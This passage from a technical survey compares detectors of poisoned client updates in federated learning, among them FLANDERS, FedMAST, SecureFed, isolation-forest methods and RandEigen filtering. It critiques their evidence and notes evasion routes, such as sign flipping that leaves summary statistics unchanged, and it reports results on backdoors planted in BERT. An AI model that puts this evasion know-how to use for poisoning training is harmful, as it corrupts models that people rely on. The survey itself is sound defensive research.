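Because FLANDERS is given the number of attackers, there is also no false-alarm rate for normal operation. With no attackers, it keeps every client and should change nothing. Yet in the attack-free test on CIFAR-10, MultiKrum's accuracy was 34% without FLANDERS and 44% with it, so differences of several points between the methods may be noise.

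The choice of attackers also favoured FLANDERS over FLDetector. When an attacker corrupts new clients every round, a change in a client's behaviour is a strong signal, but an average over many past rounds is not. FLDetector used a window of 20 rounds and did no better than chance.

An attacker could instead corrupt the same clients throughout training and bias their models by the same small amount in every round. These models may be as predictable as honest ones, and the forecast would come to include the bias. Karimireddy and colleagues analysed this slow attack, and keeping a record of only one round helps little against it.

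The forecast was also fitted to very little data. With 500 parameters and 100 clients, A and B have 260,000 coefficients, but two rounds of targets contain only 100,000 numbers. The formula for A requires inverting a 500 × 500 matrix whose rank is at most 200. That matrix has no inverse, so many different choices of A fit the past data perfectly. Software can pick one, but it may not forecast well. Gabrielli and colleagues varied the distance measure and the number of parameters, but did not compare their forecast with a simple one, such as assuming that each client sends its previous model again. It is therefore unclear how much the matrix model contributes.

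FLANDERS was also tested against an attacker who runs the same forecasting model and sends its output. When the attacker guessed wrongly which parameters the server checks, FLANDERS did little harm and sometimes helped. When the attacker knew them, adding the filter to plain averaging lowered accuracy from 78% to 65% on MNIST and from 25% to 10%, the level of random guessing, on CIFAR-10. The malicious models matched the forecast better than honest ones did, so the server kept them and excluded honest clients. The list of checked parameters therefore has to stay secret.

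### Computation and storage

One pass of alternating least squares takes on the order of d³ + d²n + dn² + n³ steps. For the running example's 11 million parameters, A alone would have 121 trillion coefficients and take up 484 TB. FLANDERS therefore uses a random sample of 500 parameters, a surrogate vector like those of the autoencoder detectors. With 100 clients, 100 passes take roughly 16 billion steps, less than a third of the 54 billion subtractions needed to compare every pair of complete updates.

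Sampling also reduces the storage needed for past models. Fitting the forecast to two rounds of targets requires three rounds of models, because each forecast starts from the previous round. For 100 clients, three rounds of complete models would take up 13.2 GB, while 500 sampled parameters from each model take up 600 KB.

In tests with 80% malicious clients, sampling 100 parameters worked as well as sampling 500. Gabrielli and colleagues expect this because untargeted attacks disturb the whole model. They leave targeted attacks to future work, and the sample could entirely miss a backdoor confined to a few layers.

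FLANDERS stores only recent rounds, which keeps its history small. A longer history would cover more returning clients, but the matrix would need a column for every client picked during that time, and the server would fill in the global model for rounds a client missed. Detectors that keep a record of every client's whole past, as STAR-FL does with its running averages, need storage that grows with the number of clients.

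### Clients without a history

FLANDERS cannot make a forecast in the first round. Gabrielli and colleagues recommend using Krum, the trimmed mean or Bulyan for that round, but these rules need an honest majority. If 80% of clients are malicious from the start, the server has no reliable way to build a clean history. Gabrielli and colleagues report that the attacks began in round 1, but the caption of their accuracy plot for 80% malicious clients gives round 3, which would have left two clean rounds to learn from.

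For a client that did not take part in the previous round, the score is the squared distance between its model and the current global model, which is the squared length of its update. In the example above, if the global model is 2.0 and an honest newcomer sends 1.7, a client that flips the sign of the same update sends 2.3, and both score 0.09. The server also ranks newcomers and returning clients in one list, although a newcomer's score measures the size of its update and a returning client's score measures a forecasting error.

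Newcomers are rare in a group of hospitals that all train in every round. But if the server picks 100 phones at random from a fleet of a million, its selection would include a phone from the previous round only about once in 100 rounds. Gabrielli and colleagues accept that FLANDERS is better suited to groups of tens to hundreds of clients, and say that in a large fleet it becomes a heuristic similar to Krum. This overrates FLANDERS, because Krum at least compares clients with one another.

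One small test of random selection used ten MNIST clients, two of them malicious. Accuracy was 92% when all ten took part in each round, 83% with five and 75% with two. There were no runs without the filter, so the drop could also come from training on fewer clients.

### Later uses of history

Other detectors use simpler forecasts. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023) compares a client's model with that client's last model to pass inspection and with the previous global model. STAR-FL, the backdoor defence by Tabassum and Wu, compares each update with a moving average of the client's updates. As published, the average already includes the update under test, so a client's first update always matches it exactly. The server then flags the smaller group of clients, which again assumes that most clients are honest.

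*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) tracks the training loss that each client reports and, after a warm-up phase, flags sudden departures from its trend. This takes almost no storage, but an attacker can report a normal loss alongside a malicious update.

*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) presents FedMAST, which addresses the patient attacker more directly. The server summarises each update in 28 numbers, such as its length and how its change is spread across layers. It compares most of these numbers with those of other clients and with a history of accepted updates. For each client, it also keeps a running average of small shifts in the structure of the layers' changes, including their direction, so that a steady bias builds up instead of becoming the norm.

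FedMAST's evaluation used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Against an attack that keeps each layer's change close to the honest direction, FedMAST caught 99.7% of malicious updates. Without the running averages, it caught only 29.6%, which is good evidence that a long history helps against attackers who limit how far their updates deviate from honest ones.

The main tests started from a history of 50 attack-free rounds. In one test without that history, the server accepted malicious updates in the first two rounds and rejected them in the 98 rounds that followed. But that attack scaled up its updates, which makes them detectable in a single round. The server uses a client's running averages only after the client has appeared five times, which takes about 50 rounds in this setup. For the fleet of a million phones, it would take about 50,000 rounds. The server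 also has to recognise returning clients, and Subramanian and colleagues did not test attackers who come back under new identities.

FedMAST added 9.1% to the running time, or 2.7 seconds per round, for a model with only 0.27 million parameters. Across the six main attacks, the server rejected 13.5% of honest updates overall but 69.2% of those from five sets of client data. These five sets accounted for a third of all false alarms. Subramanian and colleagues suggest calibrating the detector separately for each client.

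## Combining several measurements in one classifier

Clustering, reconstruction error and forecasting each rely on one kind of evidence, so an attacker can evade any one of them with an update that looks normal by that measure. A server can instead combine several measurements of each update. Two detectors with similar names, from unrelated teams, do this. SecureFed (2025) combines PCA with a test of each client's model on data held by the server. SecureFed-AI (2026) reduces each update to 11 statistics and passes them to an isolation forest, an outlier detector built from random decision trees.

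### SecureFed: testing each client's model

Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues (2025), in *SecureFed*, describe a server that takes these steps in every round:

1. It reduces each update to five numbers with PCA, clusters the results with K-means and gives each client c an anomaly score A_c.
2. It adds the client's update to the global model to make a temporary model, and measures that model's loss L_c (its average error) on test data.
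3. It measures the length G_c of the update.
4. It combines the three measurements into a trust score.
5. It sorts the clients into three "learning zones" of high, uncertain and low trust, and multiplies each client's usual averaging weight by a factor for its zone.

The trust score is

T_c = α·(1 − A_c/τ) + β·(1 − L_c/L_max) + γ·G_c/G_max

Here τ is a threshold that the server calibrates on the test data, L_max and G_max are the largest loss and length in the round, and α, β and γ are weights. Kavuri and colleagues do not publish the weights, the zone boundaries or the zone factors.

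The last term rewards long updates, on the assumption that short ones are associated with manipulation. But an attacker who scales up an update to replace the model sends the longest one in the round and receives the full γ, so the other two terms have to outweigh this. Suppose all three weights are one third, and a malicious client's update is twice as long as an honest client's.

| Client | A/τ | Loss | Length | PCA term | Loss term | Length term | Trust score |
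|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Malicious | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Without the loss term, the honest client would average 0.50 and the malicious one 0.60, so the server would trust the attacker more.

The experiments also suggest that the loss term matters most. Kavuri and colleagues trained a model on MNIST for three rounds with 20 clients that all had the same mix of digits. Malicious clients flipped the labels of one class. The test data came from a separate public collection of handwritten digits. The only baseline was federated averaging.

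| Malicious clients | Accuracy with federated averaging | Accuracy with SecureFed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.49% | 95.49% |
| 30% | 92.71% | 93.11% |
| 48% | 84.42% | 92.50% |

They then removed one component at a time, apparently with 48% of clients malicious, since the accuracy of the full version is the same.

| Version | Accuracy | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full SecureFed | 92.50% | 75% |
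| Without PCA | 91.61% | 66.75% |
| Without the test loss | 88.54% | 38.25% |
| Yes-or-no filter instead of trust scores | 89.27% | 45.05% |

This is weak evidence. The gain is only 0.4 points when 30% of clients are attackers, and the large gain at 48% comes from one dataset, one attack and three rounds. The 48% figure is also inconsistent with 20 clients, since it would mean 9.6 attackers. Without a false-alarm rate, the 75% detection rate is hard to interpret, because a server that distrusted three quarters of all clients at random would also catch 75% of the attackers on average.

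### What a loss test can miss

A loss test measures the damage an update does, so it does not need an honest majority. SecureFed gives up part of this advantage by dividing each loss by the largest in the round. Its loss term is one minus this ratio, so if one attacker's model has a loss of 100, a second attacker with a loss of 2.0 gets a term of 0.98, close to the 0.995 of an honest client with a loss of 0.5.

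Backdoors are harder to detect because a backdoored model has a normal loss on ordinary test images. Differences between clients' data can also make an honest client look malicious. For example, a client with examples of only two digits may send a model that does badly on the other eight. Kavuri and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every client the same mix of data, and they acknowledge that an unusual update is a less reliable sign of malice when clients' data differ.

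Raza, Li and colleagues (2022) add in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* that an attacker who has the test examples can train on them to do well on the test, and that an honest client with little data may do poorly.

A server could ask clients for their own loss instead of running its own tests, as *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* does. But the malicious client in that experiment was detectable because it manipulated the loss it reported. Other attackers could report a normal loss.

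### A one-class classifier on activations

Raza and colleagues get more information from the same kind of test. Their server trains a reference model on public data. For every training example, the server records the activations of the last convolutional layer, the input itself and the probability the model gives to the class. It then trains a one-class support vector machine on these records. This classifier learns a boundary around most of them and flags anything outside it.

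To check a client, the server loads the client's parameters into the reference model, runs public test examples through it and counts the share of records that fall outside the boundary. It rejects the update if this share exceeds

h_test + |h_test − h_train|

where h_test and h_train are the shares for the clean reference model on its test and training examples. The server can therefore set the threshold before it sees any client's update.

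The experiments used heartbeat recordings and motion-sensor data, with two honest clients and one attacker. The attacker tried eight attacks, including random labels, swapped labels, enlarged sign flipping and Gaussian noise.

| Data | Threshold | Honest clients | Malicious client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | 25% | 9.7–22.1% | 47.7–100% |
| Motion sensors | 30% | 10.0–23.5% | 81.2–100% |

The server caught every attack and rejected no honest client. The lowest malicious share, 47.7%, came from swapping the labels of only two heartbeat classes, so the share also roughly indicates how much of the data an attacker has corrupted. For heartbeats, the closest honest client was only 2.9 points from the threshold. Each honest client had only 40–50% fewer examples of one class than the others, and clients with more unusual data could cross the threshold.

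Raza and colleagues acknowledge that the method will miss small changes, which could add up if many clients collude, and that none of the attackers they tested knew about the detector. The method also needs public data that cover every class, so it suits stable tasks better than tasks involving rare diseases or new kinds of cyberattack.

### How an isolation forest works

The one-class classifier describes normal data and looks for departures from it. *Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) instead proposes counting how many random cuts it takes to separate a point from the others. Outliers are few and far from the rest, so they usually need fewer cuts.

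The algorithm builds each tree as follows:

1. It draws a random sample of n points from the data.
2. It picks one feature (one of the numbers that describe each point) at random, then a random split value between the lowest and highest values of that feature in the sample.
3. It sends points below the split value to the left branch and the others to the right.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 within each branch until every point is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.

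The path length h(x) is the number of splits that point x passes through. The forest averages it over all the trees to get E[h(x)], and the anomaly score is

s(x, n) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n))

c(n) = 2·H(n−1) − 2·(n−1)/n

H(m) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about ln m + 0.577 for large m. The constant c(n) is the average path length in a random tree of n points, so a point with an average path scores 0.5. Shorter paths give scores closer to 1.

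Suppose five clients send updates with lengths 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 10. The first split is chosen uniformly at random between 1.0 and 10, and it has an 8.7/9, or 97%, chance of falling between 1.3 and 10 and isolating the long update. If the split is at 6.2, the long update has a path length of 1. A second split at 1.15 then separates 1.0 and 1.1 from 1.2 and 1.3, and a third split in each pair gives all four honest updates a path length of 3.

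For points on a line, Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, give an exact formula for the average over infinitely many trees with no depth limit. For each gap between neighbouring points, they divide the width of the gap by the distance from x to its far end, and they add up the results. For the update of length 10, the sum is 8.7/8.7 + 0.1/8.8 + 0.1/8.9 + 0.1/9 = 1.03. With c(5) = 2.57, the scores are:

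| Length of update | Average path length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.80 | 0.47 |
| 1.1 | 3.48 | 0.39 |
| 1.2 | 3.49 | 0.39 |
| 1.3 | 2.83 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 0.76 |

An isolation forest splits on one feature at a time, so it can miss unusual combinations of features. In *Extended Isolation Forest*, Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018) tested a forest on two clusters of points, around (0, 10) and (10, 0). The forest also gave low anomaly scores to the empty areas around (0, 0) and (10, 10), because each coordinate there is common on its own. Their remedy is to cut the data at random angles. Without it, an attacker could escape detection by combining one group's normal length with another group's normal sparsity.

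### SecureFed-AI: eleven statistics per update

*SecureFed-AI* (Khudier, Abbas and Abdulhadi, 2026) feeds 11 statistics of each update to an isolation forest of 100 trees, but names only five of them. *FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025), a related detector, uses nine statistics and names them all. Four of these are among the five named in *SecureFed-AI*. The table covers the ten statistics named in the two papers.

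| Statistic | What it can reveal | Named for |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | A constant added to every parameter | Both |
| Standard deviation | Added noise, or an update that the attacker scaled up | Both |
| L1 norm (sum of absolute values) | A large total change, even if every single change is small | Both |
| L2 norm (length) | Scaling, as in model replacement | Both |
| Sparsity (share of values at or near zero) | Noise that fills in the zeros, or a change confined to few parameters | SecureFed-AI |
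| Minimum and maximum | A few extreme parameters | FIDELIS |
| Range | The same, in one number | FIDELIS |
| Skewness | A few large changes on one side of the mean | FIDELIS |
| Kurtosis | A change concentrated in a small share of the parameters | FIDELIS |

Khudier and colleagues train the forest on updates from the first three rounds, which they assume are honest. The server converts each later update's score into a "threat probability" between 0 and 1 and flags the client if this exceeds 0.8, but never flags more than 40% of clients in a round. It combines the remaining updates with a weighted mixture of federated averaging, the trimmed mean and Krum. The weight of federated averaging is 0.6·exp(−2R), where R is the mean threat probability of all clients. Krum has a nonzero weight only when R is above 0.7, and the trimmed mean has the remaining weight.

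Training the forest only on honest updates makes it worse at detecting outliers. If the forest in the example had learned from the four honest updates alone, an update of length 10 or even 10,000 would land on the same side of every split as the one of length 1.3, and all three would score 0.56. An outlier stands out in such a forest only if it is extreme in several statistics at once.

The threshold is also hard to interpret. Isolating a point takes at least one split, so in a forest grown from 12 updates (four clients over three rounds) the highest possible score is 2^(−1/4.21) = 0.85. Attackers' threat probabilities averaged 0.92 in the experiments, so they must have been converted from the forest's scores, but Khudier and colleagues do not define the conversion.

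### What a few statistics lose

The five named statistics do not depend on the order of the parameters. If an attacker shuffled all the values in an update, it would be useless to the model but have the same mean, spread, norms and sparsity. Flipping every sign is nearly as hard to detect with these statistics. The updates (0.4, −0.2, 0.1, −0.3) and (−0.4, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3) have opposite effects on the model but the same five statistics. PCA or a random sample of parameters would place them far apart.

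Totals also hide changes to a small part of the network, as distances between complete updates do. The final-layer attack in the running example makes the whole update only 0.2% longer. The server could compute the statistics separately for each layer, as FedMAST does with some of its 28 numbers. But an attacker who knows which statistics the server uses still has to match only a few numbers, and can otherwise choose millions of parameter values freely. An autoencoder or a PCA projection also discards most of the update, but it keeps information about which parameters changed together.

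### The evidence for SecureFed-AI

Khudier and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, to classify 50,000 film reviews as positive or negative. One of the four clients was malicious. The share of positive reviews ranged from 20% to 80% across clients. Training took 30 rounds, and the results are averages over five runs.

| Attack | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
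|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 98.7% | 4.2% |
| Model poisoning, including sign flipping | 96.4% | 3.8% |
| Backdoor | 94.2% | 5.1% |
| Overall | 96.4% | 4.4% |

Under attack, the model's accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 73.4% for federated averaging, 84.1% for the trimmed mean and 86.8% for Krum. The detection rate stayed at 94% or higher in tests with up to 64 clients, but fell to 89.7% with five statistics instead of 11.

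These figures are inconsistent, though they would be impressive for a detector that needs so little computation. The 40% cap lets the server flag at most one of four clients per round. With one attacker and three honest clients, the overall rates imply an average of 0.964 + 3 × 0.044 = 1.1 flags per round, which exceeds the cap. The excess could come from including rounds without an attack in the false-alarm rate, but Khudier and colleagues do not mention any. When they removed the isolation forest, the detection rate was still 67.3%, and they do not explain what detected the attacks. They also report a 91.7% detection rate for the trimmed mean, which does not identify clients.

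The paper's headline gain of 6.9 points over federated averaging is not evidence for the detector either. It is the difference between the method's 94.2% accuracy without an attack and 87.3% for federated averaging, but another table in the paper lists federated averaging at 91.2% without an attack. The changes to BERT's training contributed 5.8 points, more than the detector's 4.3.

The high detection rate for sign flipping is especially surprising because sign flipping barely changes the named statistics. The attackers may also have scaled up their updates, or the six unnamed statistics may include a comparison with other clients. Readers can't check these explanations without the full list of statistics.

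### FIDELIS: statistics from a test run

Carney and colleagues combine summary statistics with a test on public data. Their system has no central server, and the clients vote on each update through a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single member controls. Each client runs the public data through every submitted model in batches and records how the gradients change. It computes the nine statistics for each batch, then takes each statistic's mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and range across batches, which gives 45 numbers. An isolation forest trained on clean runs classifies these numbers.

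The task was to tell cats from dogs with ResNet-18. The experiments used 50, 100 or 150 clients, of which 25% were malicious and relabelled dogs as cats in 35% of their data. After the first few passes over the data, the forest generally caught 95–100% of the malicious updates, but its F1 score was only 70–75%. These figures imply that it flagged 19–29% of honest clients. That is expected of a forest trained only on clean examples, because it gives outliers and the more unusual honest clients similar scores.

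The global model's accuracy stayed above 98% with up to 35% of clients malicious. However, Carney and colleagues do not report a run without the defence, and the network was pretrained to recognise objects, so the accuracy is little evidence that the defence works.

### Supervised classifiers

All the detectors in this section learn from clean examples or from the unlabelled updates of a round, although *FedRecover* (2022) describes detecting malicious clients as binary classification, the standard task for supervised learning. Kavuri and colleagues list a scoring model trained on attack datasets among their contributions, but their algorithm and experiments do not include one.

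Labelled attacks are scarce, and Szalai and Horváth point out that supervised models also tend to learn the known anomalies instead of the limits of normal behaviour, so they miss new kinds of anomaly. These models may be more useful for evidence that doesn't come from the updates, such as the IP addresses, network behaviour and social connections mentioned in *FedRecover*. Platforms already use such evidence to find fake accounts, and an operator is more likely to have labelled data of this kind.

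### Two very different running costs

Computing summary statistics takes one pass over each update. At about ten operations per parameter, the 100 updates of the running example need 11 billion operations per round, a fifth of the 54 billion subtractions needed to compare every pair. Scoring the updates with 100 trees adds fewer than 100,000 comparisons.

Testing models takes far more computation than calculating the statistics. ResNet-18 needs about 0.56 billion multiplications to classify one image of 32 × 32 pixels, so testing 100 clients' models on 1,000 images each takes 56 trillion, about 5,000 times the work of calculating the statistics. The computation grows with the number of clients, the number of test images and the size of the model. Raza and colleagues state that the computation for their method depends only on the number of clients, but this leaves out the work of running each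 model. In FIDELIS, every client tests every update, so 100 clients run 10,000 tests per round.

Khudier and colleagues found that their system added 370 milliseconds to the 2,850 milliseconds that federated averaging took, an overhead of 13%. Computing the statistics took 45 milliseconds, running the forest took 120, and applying the mixture of combining rules took 180. The system also used 85 MB more memory and 12% more communication, because the model needed 28 rounds to converge instead of 25. Kavuri and colleagues did not report SecureFed's overhead, although its design is the more resource-intensive of the two.

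Testing each model on 100 images instead of 1,000 cuts the computation to a tenth but roughly triples the random error in each loss. The server could also compute statistics that need little computation for every update, and test only the models with borderline scores. If 15 of the 100 models were borderline, testing them on 1,000 images would take 8.4 trillion multiplications. However, an attacker whose update matched the statistics of honest updates would avoid the test.

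## Random projection and repeated filtering

Detectors that score updates one at a time can miss a group of attackers who each send an update that looks ordinary. Iterative filtering, a method from statistics, looks for a direction in which many updates shift together. The server removes updates that lie far out in that direction and repeats the search until no direction stands out. The method goes back to *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). It has proven limits on how far attackers can move the result, but the original version needs far too much computation for a neural network. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) uses random projection to make it faster, in an aggregator called RandEigen.

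### How filtering finds a group

Suppose honest updates differ by independent noise of size σ in each of the running example's 11 million parameters, and 10 of the 100 clients want to move the mean by σ in some direction. On average, each must shift its update by 10σ in that direction. A typical honest update is already √d·σ, or about 3,317σ, away from the mean, and the shift increases that distance by only 0.015σ, so a check on the length of single updates would not catch it.

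Along the chosen direction, however, the variance rises from σ² to about 10σ². *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) gives the general argument. If a share ε of the updates moves the mean by δ in some direction, those updates must lie δ/ε from the true mean on average, so they add at least ε·(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance. If no direction has an unusually large variance, any remaining malicious updates barely shift the mean, so the server can safely use it without finding them all.

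In the randomised version that Lee and colleagues build on, the server does the following:

1. It computes the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining updates.
2. It finds the leading eigenvector v, which is the first principal component.
3. If the variance along v is below a threshold, it stops and returns the mean.
4. Otherwise, it measures each update's distance from the mean along v and removes the update with probability p_i/p_max, where p_i is that distance and p_max is the largest one.
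5. It goes back to step 1, for at most 2εn passes.

In the five-update example from the section on PCA, the four honest updates lie 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 from the mean along the leading direction, and the malicious one lies 1.6 away. The filter removes them with probabilities of 25%, 19%, 31%, 25% and 100%. The first four probabilities add up to 100%, so on average the filter removes one honest client along with the attacker. The distances on each side of a mean always have the same total, and Lee and colleagues use this to prove that, while the attack is still large, the filter removes at least as many outliers as ordinary updates on average. If all four honest updates survive the first pass, the variance along the leading direction drops from 0.644 to 0.0075 and the filter can stop.

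### Bias and the number of parameters

The bias of a combining rule is the distance between its result and the mean of the honest updates. In the introductory example with ten clients and one parameter, the honest mean was 0.10, so the plain mean of −1.0 had a bias of 1.1 and the median of 0.095 had a bias of 0.005.

Rules that treat each parameter separately, such as the median and the trimmed mean, make small errors that add up across parameters. If 10 of 100 clients send very high values for a parameter, the median moves up by about 0.14σ. If they do this for all d ≈ 11 million parameters, the total bias is 0.14σ × √d, or about 460σ. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the bias of both the median and the geometric median can grow with √d. Filtering avoids this because it uses all parameters together. With enough updates, its bias is at most a constant times √ε·s, where s is the largest standard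 deviation of honest updates in any direction.

In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) tested the filter on artificial data with 100 to 400 dimensions and 10% of the points corrupted. The errors of the plain mean, the geometric median and two other methods grew with the number of dimensions, while the filter was almost as accurate as the mean of the clean points. A direct implementation of the 2016 method often removed no outliers, so they adjusted the cutoff until the filter removed roughly the expected share of points.

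They also tested the filter on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, which form a rough map of Europe when PCA reduces them to two dimensions. Adding false points ruined the map, and the filter largely restored it. But the filter also removed real people from Eastern Europe and Turkey, who were rare in the data (only four were from Turkey). In federated learning, it could likewise remove honest clients whose data is rare.

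The artificial data had 1,000 points for every dimension, but the running example has only 100 updates for 11 million dimensions, or 110,000 dimensions per update. The guarantee for filtering does not apply there, because its proof needs on the order of d/ε updates, which would mean 110 million clients in one round if 10% were malicious. With only 100 updates, independent noise alone produces a variance of about 110,000σ² along some direction, which hides the attackers' 10σ². Filtering can still catch attacks much larger than this, and Lee and colleagues point out that malicious updates are often much larger than honest ones.

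### Why the original method is too slow

The covariance matrix of the running example has d² entries and would take up 484 TB, like the d × d matrix in FLANDERS. Implementations therefore split each update into blocks of parameters and filter the blocks separately, which weakens the guarantee for the update as a whole.

The table below shows how Lee and colleagues compare the methods. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and s is again the largest standard deviation of the honest updates.

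| Method | Largest possible bias | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, geometric median | √d·s | n·d |
| Filtering | s | ε·n·d³ |
| No-regret (an alternative to filtering) | s | (n + d³)·d |
| Sum-of-squares methods | s | polynomial in n and d |
| Tukey median (a median taken over all directions at once) | s | no efficient method known |
| RandEigen | s | n·d |

The RandEigen paper calls its method the first aggregator to combine a bias independent of d with a running time close to n·d, but Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) had already proved both properties for another algorithm in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. They noted that a single filtering pass takes only about n·d steps because the server never has to write out the covariance matrix. However, if attackers spread out over many orthogonal directions, a filter that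 follows one direction at a time may need up to d passes. Their algorithm reduces the number of passes by scoring updates on all the suspicious directions at once.

RandEigen's practical advantage is that the server doesn't need to know how much honest updates normally vary. The original filter needs a limit on this variance to set the threshold in step 3, and Dong and colleagues assume the limit is known. A server that has never seen clean training would have to guess it.

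### How RandEigen works

RandEigen reduces each update from d parameters to k numbers before finding the leading direction. The server fills a d × k matrix A with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/k, then multiplies each update by A. Each of the k numbers is a random weighted sum of all d parameters, and the Euclidean length of the new vector is close to that of the update.

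The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma makes this precise. If k is proportional to ln(n)/error², a random projection very probably keeps the distance between every pair of n points within a factor of 1 ± error. The number of original dimensions does not matter. Lee and colleagues choose a larger k than this rule suggests:

k = ln(d)/error²

With an error of 0.1, the running example has k = 16.2/0.01, or about 1,620.

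The server then finds the leading direction of the short vectors with power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the covariance matrix. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along the leading eigenvector by λ_1, the largest eigenvalue, and its component along the next eigenvector by λ_2, so after N steps the second component has shrunk by a factor of (λ_2/λ_1)^N relative to the first. In the five-update example, with eigenvalues of 0.644 and 0.004, one step is nearly enough. The formula that Lee and colleagues use gives 42 steps for the running example. If the two largest eigenvalues are almost equal, the method converges much more slowly, but in that case no single direction stands out.

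The removal step is the same as in the original filter. When the server removes a short vector, it also removes the full update that it came from. It stops when one of three things happens:

- The leading eigenvalue has changed by no more than 0.001% since the previous pass.
- The server has made 2εn passes.
- No more than (1 − 5ε)·n updates remain.

The method returns the mean of the remaining full updates, so the projection affects which clients the server removes but adds no error to the updates it keeps. The operator no longer has to supply a variance threshold but still has to supply ε, the share of malicious clients.

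### Speed and accuracy in the experiments

Lee and colleagues found that RandEigen was about 15 times as fast as a filter that works in blocks when the blocks had 1,000 parameters, and over 300 times as fast when they had more than 8,000. The gap widens because the block filter's computation grows with the square of the block size. The factor of 15 is the more useful figure, because the only reason to use large blocks is to get closer to the original guarantee. In the image tests, which had 100 clients and a model of about 262,000 parameters, RandEigen took 2 to 3 seconds per round, the block filter took 32 to 42, and plain averaging took less than 0.01.

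The image models were trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for 100 rounds. Another test fine-tuned BERT on film reviews with 20 clients. The table shows results with 20% of clients malicious. Where it gives two figures, they are for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, in that order.

| Attack | Measure | No defence | Block filter | RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two image backdoors | Attack success | 20–35% | 3–14% | 3–14% |
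| Targeted model poisoning | Attack success | 100% / 100% | 30% / 30% | 10% / 10% |
| Attack on the trimmed mean | Accuracy | 14.7% / 12.3% | 94.1% / 78.0% | 94.1% / 77.8% |
| HiDRA | Accuracy | 10.0% / 8.8% | 9.8% / 10.1% | 93.4% / 76.8% |
| Backdoor in BERT | Attack success | 100% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| HiDRA on BERT | Accuracy | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |

RandEigen and the block filter are about equally good against most of these attacks, but RandEigen is clearly better against HiDRA, an attack designed to defeat existing filters. This is good evidence that RandEigen improves on the block filter. However, HiDRA was not designed with RandEigen in mind, and Lee and colleagues did not build a new attack against their own method.

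Without an attack, RandEigen did not reduce accuracy on the image tasks, but it lowered accuracy on BERT from 94.5% with plain averaging to 92.5%. In ordinary centralised training, it cut the success rate of one attack from 87% to 4% and of another from 93% to 3%. The defence remained effective with up to 33% of clients malicious. Above that, either the model's accuracy collapsed or the attacks succeeded as often as without a defence.

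### Inner products instead of a projection

Lee and colleagues do not compare RandEigen with an exact method that avoids the large covariance matrix. One exists and, by a rough count, needs fewer operations than RandEigen in the running example.

Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the updates after subtracting their mean. The covariance matrix is XᵀX/n, with d × d entries. The matrix G = XXᵀ has only n × n entries, each of which is the inner product of two clients' updates. Suppose u is the leading eigenvector of G and λ is its eigenvalue. Then v = Xᵀu/√λ is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and the projections of the updates onto it are

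Xv = XXᵀu/√λ = √λ·u

The entries of u are therefore the distances the filter needs, up to a common factor that cancels in p_i/p_max, so the server never has to compute v.

| | RandEigen | Inner products |
|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | n·d·k = 1.8 × 10¹² | n²·d = 1.1 × 10¹¹ |
| Matrix to search for the leading direction | 1,620 × 1,620 | 100 × 100 |
| Random numbers needed | 18 billion | none |
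| Error in distances | about 10% | only rounding |

The exact method needs about a sixteenth of the operations that random projection does, or half of that if the server uses the symmetry of G. The random matrix A would take up 71 GB if the server stored all of it at once, 16 times as much as the updates. Later passes of the exact method take almost no computation, because the server only deletes the rows and columns of removed clients from G and subtracts the new mean.

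The server can also compute G in blocks without weakening the guarantee. It calculates a 100 × 100 matrix for each block of parameters, adds these matrices to get exactly G, and filters once at the end.

Projection needs fewer operations than the exact method when k is smaller than n. At an error of 0.1, this would take more than 1,620 clients per round in the running example, or about 3,240 if the exact method uses the symmetry. With 100 clients, k is smaller than n only at errors above 0.4. The exact method is therefore better for a group of hospitals or for rounds of a few hundred phones. Projection makes sense for rounds with many thousands of clients, where n² becomes the larger problem.

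A recent speed test seems to contradict this. In *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) project each update to 4,096 numbers, compute Krum's choice or similar weights from these short vectors, and apply the weights to the full updates. With 50 clients on CIFAR-10, this cut Krum's running time from about 8 seconds to 0.07. But even though seven-eighths of the entries in their random matrix are zero, the projection takes 50 × 4,096/8 = 25,600 operations per parameter, compared with 50 × 50 = 2,500 for the exact matrix of inner products.

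The difference in running time is probably due to how the programs ran. A projection is one large matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very quickly, while a Krum program that compares pairs of updates one after another cannot make good use of them. The running time also hardly changed when Zuo and colleagues reduced k from 4,096 to 1,024, so it probably did not depend much on the number of multiplications in the projection. The exact inner products can also be computed with one matrix multiplication, which should run at least as fast, though Zuo and colleagues did not test this.

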